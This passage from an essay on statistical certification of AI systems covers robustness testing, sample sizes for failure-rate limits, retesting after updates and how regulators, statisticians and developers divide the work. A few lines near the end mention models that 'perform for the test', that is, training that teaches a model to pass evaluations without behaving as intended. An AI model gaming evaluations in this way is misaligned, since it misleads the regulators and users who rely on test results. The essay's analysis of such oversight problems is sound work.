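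The choice of images also matters. The aeroplane category had the highest score, but the researchers had expected a high score because they used pictures of only one type of airliner. Levy and Perl accept that the result depends on a representative sample, and that a badly chosen domain would produce a certificate for the wrong thing.

Many inputs also fail the normality test. In the original RoMA study, fewer than 13% of the images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. After it, RoMA produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The published averages therefore exclude the remaining cases, which may be more or less robust than those included.

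RoMA is even harder to apply to language. Levy and colleagues tested it on two versions of BERT, a small language model, that label sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with others of similar meaning, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they added typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. The robustness estimates were still close to the exact values (94.44% against 94.61% for one version, and 93.94% against 93.84% for the other), but these are again failure rates of about 6%.

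Levy and Perl reply that a tester can narrow the domain until the scores are normally distributed, but must then state which inputs the certificate does not cover. If there are few enough possible inputs, the tester can instead check them all. Narrowing the domain is honest but may defeat the purpose, since the authority chose the domain to match real use and people will still make typing errors. RoMA also does not apply directly to the medical chatbot, which writes free text instead of choosing from a list of categories with a confidence for each.

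Finally, both tests leave out attackers. RoMA follows aviation practice in treating failures as random malfunctions, on the grounds that a widely used system will meet far more accidental disturbances than deliberate ones. That is reasonable for scratches on a lens, but it doesn't cover attacks. If one altered image in ten billion fools the braking system, the system meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per image, yet an attacker who finds that image can use it every time. Levy and Perl present the exclusion as deliberate, so a certificate of this kind should never replace a security test.

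### Limits that a test could verify

Levy and Perl maintain that these problems limit where their framework applies but do not undermine it. That is a fair defence of the two stages, which would work equally well with a different test. If people can recognise a system's failures, the simplest replacement test is to draw random cases from the operational domain, count the failures and calculate the exact bound.

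Limits between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are then feasible to certify, since they take between about 460 and 46,000 clean tests at 99% confidence. The chatbot's limit of 5 in 10,000 would take about 9,200, a large but reasonable number for a panel of doctors to read. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, gives similar figures and extends them to 460,000 clean trials for a limit of 1 in 100,000. A limit of 1 in a million is realistic only where a computer can both generate the cases and judge the results reliably.

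A stricter limit for a whole product may still be possible if the AI system has a backup. If the brake had a second, independent sensor system, each system could fail about 3 times in 100,000 hours and the pair would still meet 10⁻⁹ per hour. Verifying each system would take about 150,000 hours without a failure, or 150 hours in each of 1,000 cars. But it is hard to show that the two systems are independent. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected. Two neural networks that learned from similar images could easily fail on the same images too.

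Daniels and Tudor doubt that tests that find no failures can establish a failure rate for software, because software fails whenever the conditions that trigger a failure recur. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February could run without error for 35,040 hours from March 2016 and fail the next day. Random sampling partly answers this objection because it estimates how often the triggering conditions occur, but it covers only conditions that were present when the tester drew the sample.

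### Testing again after an update

A certificate applies to one version of a system. Levy and Perl would require a new test, with the same δ and ε, whenever a developer materially updates the system or its operational domain changes. They expect the test to fit into companies' usual software release process because it is automatic and needs no access to the model's internals. However, they do not define a material update. This is a serious gap for chatbots, since changing a few words in the system prompt can alter how a model answers.

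Keeping the same δ prevents a gradual decline. If a regulator compared each version only with the one before and tolerated a 10% higher failure rate each time, ten updates could raise the rate to 2.6 times its original level. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studied this kind of decline, known as bio-creep, in simulations of medical AI. Bio-creep happened regularly under approval policies that did not control the rate of wrong decisions. Two policies that controlled this rate limited bio-creep while still approving most useful updates.

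Even with a fixed limit, a developer could submit version after version until one passes by luck. One remedy is to divide a 1% chance of error over the product's lifetime, allowing 0.5% for the first version, 0.25% for the second and so on. The extra testing is modest. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the first version would need about 53,000 tests without a failure and the tenth about 115,000.

A system that is repaired after failing a test is a new version and has to start its test again from zero. A developer who sees ten failures in 10,000 hours and fixes all ten faults has no known faults left, but as Daniels and Tudor point out, this is much weaker evidence than 10,000 hours without a failure, because more faults of the same kind probably remain. Littlewood and Wright examined how long the second test should be. There is a good case for making it longer than the first, since the regulator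 now knows that the developer submitted a faulty system once and that the repair may have introduced new faults.

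## What statisticians, policymakers and developers each need from the others

Certifying a chatbot requires a risk limit, a study and the chatbot's logs, and no single group can supply all three. Policymakers have the authority to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. Statisticians know how to design a study and state how uncertain its result is. Developers hold the systems, logs and usage figures.

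Better technology will not remove this dependence. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that if two possible states of the world would produce exactly the same data but have different answers to a question, no method can reliably find the right answer from those data. Suppose the medical chatbot's logs contain every conversation in full but nothing about what users did next. The logs could be identical whether a third of users followed dangerous advice or two thirds did, so the harm could differ by a factor of two, and reading more conversations would not settle which figure is right. To settle it, somebody has to contact users, or make an assumption about what they did and defend it.

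Sosa and Betancourt expect AI to take over much of the technical work of statistics. But they argue that computing power cannot settle which consequences matter, and that even a very capable system has no authority of its own to accept the remaining risk.

### One question, three groups

If a regulator asks how often a medical chatbot gives harmful advice, the answer depends on five decisions. Statisticians, policymakers and developers can each contribute to all five.

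| Decision | Policymakers | Statisticians | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harmful advice | Choose the harm | Check that graders can apply the definition consistently | Show how users really describe symptoms |
| Which conversations to sample | Choose the users and period that the limit covers | Draw the sample and calculate its size | Supply logs and usage figures, and disclose gaps |
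| Who grades them | Approve an independent panel | Measure the graders' errors | Provide transcripts without names |
| What to publish | Set the minimum | State the uncertainty | Identify the version and its settings |
| What triggers action | Choose the limit and the consequence | Calculate false alarms and delays | Repair or withdraw the product |

The definition of a harmful answer can by itself decide whether a chatbot meets a safety limit. Suppose the limit is 5 harmful answers in 10,000 conversations. In 3 of every 10,000, the chatbot tells someone with emergency symptoms to wait. In another 4, it describes the illness accurately but never mentions emergency care. The chatbot meets the limit if only the first kind of answer counts as harmful and exceeds it if both do. The choice depends on what a medical adviser owes a patient, so a policymaker should make it, before anyone knows the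 result. But a policymaker who has never seen the conversation logs may not realise that the second kind exists.

Gaps in the logs can matter just as much. Suppose a fifth of the conversations take place in other companies' apps, which keep no records, and the failure rate in the rest is 3 in 10,000. If the missing conversations contain no failures, the overall rate is 2.4 in 10,000. If failures are five times as common in them as in the rest, the overall rate is 5.4 in 10,000, which is over the limit. A statistician can calculate this range, but reading more of the available logs won't narrow it. The developer has to disclose the gap, and the regulator may have to make the other companies keep records.

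The graders should not work for the developer or know whose product they are assessing. Mixing in transcripts from a telephone line staffed by nurses could hide the source and would also provide the human benchmark that chatbots usually lack.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities recommends that a published evaluation report record the version of the system, the test environment, the task, the method used to draw out the system's abilities and the criteria for success (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The report should also give the assumptions that connect behaviour in the test to a risk in the world. For the chatbot, those would include the share of users who follow its advice. The Consensus came out of a meeting in May, and its more than 100 contributors include staff of the leading AI companies, government safety institutes and universities.

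Few policymakers could work out the trade-off in setting a trigger for action without help. Suppose doctors read 10,000 conversations a month, and the regulator intervenes whenever they find more than five failures. A chatbot with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, well within the limit, would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Intervening only at nine or more failures would cut that chance to under 5%. But if the chatbot's true rate then doubled to 6 in 10,000, it would take six or seven months on average to trigger an intervention. A statistician can calculate these figures, but it is the regulator's job to decide how to balance needless interventions against late ones.

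### The Royal Statistical Society's proposals

Britain relies on its existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors, but the Royal Statistical Society thinks that many of them lack the expertise to do it. Regulators need statisticians because the questions they have to answer are statistical, whether or not the technology is itself a statistical model. The Society argues in *AI is Statistics* (March 2026) that the important questions about language models are statistical because the models are. That reason is not quite right, since the reliability of an aircraft is also a statistical question, although an aircraft is not a statistical model.

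In one of the society's examples, public bodies sometimes present accuracy figures for live facial recognition without information about sampling, confidence intervals or differences between demographic groups. In one of its nine recommendations, the society asks regulators to adopt a common framework that requires measures of uncertainty, separate results for subgroups and tests of robustness.

It goes too far in suggesting that statistical tests can provide "objective thresholds" for properties such as accuracy and fairness, because choosing a threshold is a value judgement.

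The society's second paper, *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026), followed in July with three cases.

AI can pick out individuals from supposedly anonymous health records by recognising rare combinations of details. The risk depends on the records, the model and any other data that someone could link to them, so it can rise even if the records don't change. The society wants regulators to measure this risk through realistic attempts to identify people. It also wants health researchers who use AI to report how much their results vary, because other teams often cannot reproduce them exactly. Several bodies oversee parts of health research, but none is responsible for checking how reliable its AI systems are.

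An AI tutor estimates what a pupil knows from a few answers and uses that estimate to choose the next lesson, so early mistakes can compound. In England, Ofsted inspects schools and Ofqual regulates qualifications, but neither has an explicit duty to check whether such a tutor is reliable. Teachers have to judge this themselves, usually without the information they need.

In finance, the Financial Conduct Authority regulates the advice that firms give rather than the tools that produce it. Under a newer service called targeted support, firms make recommendations to groups of similar customers. The quality of these recommendations depends on how similar the customers in a group are, and people with unusual finances may get worse recommendations than the average quality suggests.

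From these cases the society draws five recommendations:

1. Make one part of government responsible for finding uses of AI that no regulator covers, and for assigning them to one.
2. Evaluate AI systems in the settings where people use them, and fund research into better methods.
3. Let regulators require companies to generate evidence about high-risk systems.
4. Build up statistical expertise within regulators.
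5. Give organisations that use AI statistical guidance on how to evaluate it, including how to test a replacement model before it goes live.

The third power, to order new tests, would change the most for developers. For instance, a regulator could order the medical chatbot's developer to run the same 1,000 cases in fluent English and in the English of second-language speakers, and report both failure rates. Inspecting existing documents is of little use if a company has never run the relevant test, and companies have little incentive to look for harms they would then have to explain. Logs also cannot show how a system would have behaved in other circumstances.

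In August the society wrote to Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, to press three of the recommendations (responsibility for gaps, powers to require evidence, and statistical expertise) and ask for a meeting (*AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation*, 2026). The July paper had suggested the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as one body that could be responsible for finding gaps, but the government closed that department the same month. Phillips (2026), who chairs the society's AI task force, warned in *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* that splitting AI policy from data policy would make good decisions harder.

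The government does not appear to have published a reply. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were still examining how the regulatory framework should respond to AI and had not ruled out any intervention. In a fuller statement in October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) agreed that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks, and pointed to the more than 100 technical specialists at the AI Security Institute. The statement does not mention the society or the staffing of other regulators. The society's main concern remains unanswered, because the institute's specialists test the most advanced models and somebody still has to check AI tutors in classrooms and advice tools at banks.

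### Compulsion or voluntary standards

American statisticians have asked for many of the same things, but as voluntary measures. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Response to the OSTP Request for Information* (2025) recommended voluntary guidelines, standard statistical benchmarks, incentives for companies to share how they validate their models, and partnerships between developers, statisticians and policymakers. The association was replying to a White House request that followed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so a call for new regulatory powers would probably have had little chance of success.

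The American Statistical Association's *ASA Response to NSF Request for Information* (2025) urged the National Science Foundation to involve statisticians at every stage of AI development. It also called for shared infrastructure for evaluating models, and for evaluations rigorous enough for regulators to use.

When failures are rare, it is doubtful that the market will reward companies that follow good statistical practice. The association expects it to, because customers will prefer fair and accountable products. But if the medical chatbot fails in 3 of every 10,000 conversations, someone who has 20 conversations a year has a 0.6% chance of experiencing a failure that year, and may not recognise it. Customers can choose the safer product only if companies publish comparable failure rates, and the company with the worst rate has the least reason to publish its own. Voluntary standards could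 still be a good way to settle the methods before a regulator makes them compulsory.

### Secrets, staff and control of the metrics

Developers can object that outside testing would expose their trade secrets. Bengio and colleagues describe a "double-blind" arrangement in which the evaluators cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. Hiding the tests also makes it harder to train a model to pass them. The Singapore contributors think secure testing of this kind is possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each type of evaluation needs and do much of the engineering.

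The contributors also point out that rivals can gain from sharing safety information, as Boeing and Airbus do, because one company's accident can damage trust in all of them. This is a good argument for sharing test methods and incident reports, but it is less persuasive for failure rates, which a competitor could use in its advertising.

The most sensitive information in the chatbot's logs belongs to patients. Removing the name from a conversation about a rare disease in a small town may not hide who wrote it, which is the problem in the Royal Statistical Society's health case. Doctors could read the transcripts on a secure system and release only the counts. But access alone is not enough, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator who can open any conversation still cannot estimate a failure rate without a random sample.

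Regulators' shortage of trained staff is harder to fix quickly. The Royal Statistical Society suggests creating statistical teams within regulators or a pool of experts that several regulators share. Some British regulators already cooperate on digital matters through a forum, the DRCF. Its *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026) lists the competition, communications and financial regulators among its members. The medicines regulator, which would oversee the chatbot if it counted as a medical device, is not a member, so a pool based at the DRCF would have to serve non-members too.

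Statisticians also have gaps in their skills. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records a 2024 discussion among leading American statisticians. One of them, Abel Rodriguez, said that the profession still does not regularly teach basic software skills, and that statisticians are often very good at studying one data set in depth but less good at thinking about systems that run repeatedly without expert supervision, such as chatbots. AI tools can do some of the missing programming, but a regulator would still need someone who can tell when the analysis answers the wrong question.

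Developers also greatly influence how others judge them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. Companies report scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on those tests. The law does little to correct this as long as it lets companies choose their own metrics.

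*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) responds to such problems by calling for better measurement tools. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) objects that benchmarks miss how models "perform for the test" and proposes basing oversight on inquiry instead. The two approaches suit different tasks. An investigator who follows up complaints may discover a kind of failure that nobody had defined, but would have to count to show that it happens fewer than 5 times in 10,000 conversations.

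One practical safeguard is to have someone other than the developer choose the definition, the sample and the graders. Statisticians should also be involved early. At a meeting on official statistics, reported in the National Academies' *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI Carefully*, one speaker objected to treating them as "downstream reviewers" who approve a system after its release. But a statistician who helped to build a system is no longer an independent judge of it, so the developer and the regulator would each need their own statisticians.

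### Fast models and missing people

A developer may replace a model before a careful study of it is finished. If three doctors each spend three minutes on every one of the roughly 9,200 conversations needed to certify the chatbot, the work takes 1,380 hours, or about four weeks for a team of ten.

Much of the preparation, including the definition, the panel and the sampling plan, can carry over from one model version to the next. The American Statistical Association notes that many statistical methods work for any model. The Royal Statistical Society's check on replacement models would need a fixed limit to prevent a gradual decline.

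The developer can also limit use of a new version while the study runs. Bengio and colleagues compare this to drug trials, which begin with small, controlled tests and expand gradually. If the new version handled 1% of the chatbot's million daily conversations for four weeks, that would be 280,000 conversations instead of 28 million. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, there would be 84 failures instead of 8,400.

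These arrangements could still leave out the people who bear the harm. Patients may define harm differently from doctors. A patient who cannot easily pay for an ambulance might consider a needless emergency warning a serious failure, while a panel of doctors might count it as caution. Webb (2026), in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?*, argues that many AI tools never get past a pilot, and that involving communities from the start could be the key to making them work in practice.

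Users can also notice problems before experts do. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. A regulator could monitor such forums cheaply to find harms worth defining, although it could not use the posts to calculate how often those harms occur.

Some people are missing from the data altogether. In a discussion recorded by Donoho and colleagues, the biostatistician Xihong Lin described scores that predict disease from a person's genes. Over 20 years, 86% of the underlying studies had covered European populations. The scores were only about 50% as accurate for Asian populations as for Europeans, and about 25% as accurate for African populations. More data from the same groups would not have solved the problem. The Singapore contributors similarly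 say that research on AI's effects on society has to include the estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI as well as those who do. The chatbot's logs, for example, contain nothing about patients who wait longer because a clinic has cut its telephone staff.

### Precedents in medicine

Medicine provides the best evidence that the three groups can work together. The Royal Statistical Society cites Britain's Health Technology Assessment Programme as a precedent. Britain set up the programme after medical research in the early 1990s grew faster than the methods for judging which treatments were effective and worth their cost. The society credits the programme with making Britain a world leader in evaluating healthcare, and sees a similar opportunity in AI.

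The FDA's former rule on heart risk in diabetes drugs divided the work in a similar way. The FDA set the limit, statistical calculations determined how large the trials had to be, and companies ran them. The trial results later gave the FDA good evidence for dropping the rule.

These cases show that the arrangement can work, but drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate that most AI developers lack. A drug company generally cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted the evidence, and the drug it sells is the same one it tested. The Royal Statistical Society's proposed power to demand evidence would give AI regulators some of the same leverage. It would work best with a deadline, because a company that can keep selling its product during a study has little reason to finish it quickly.
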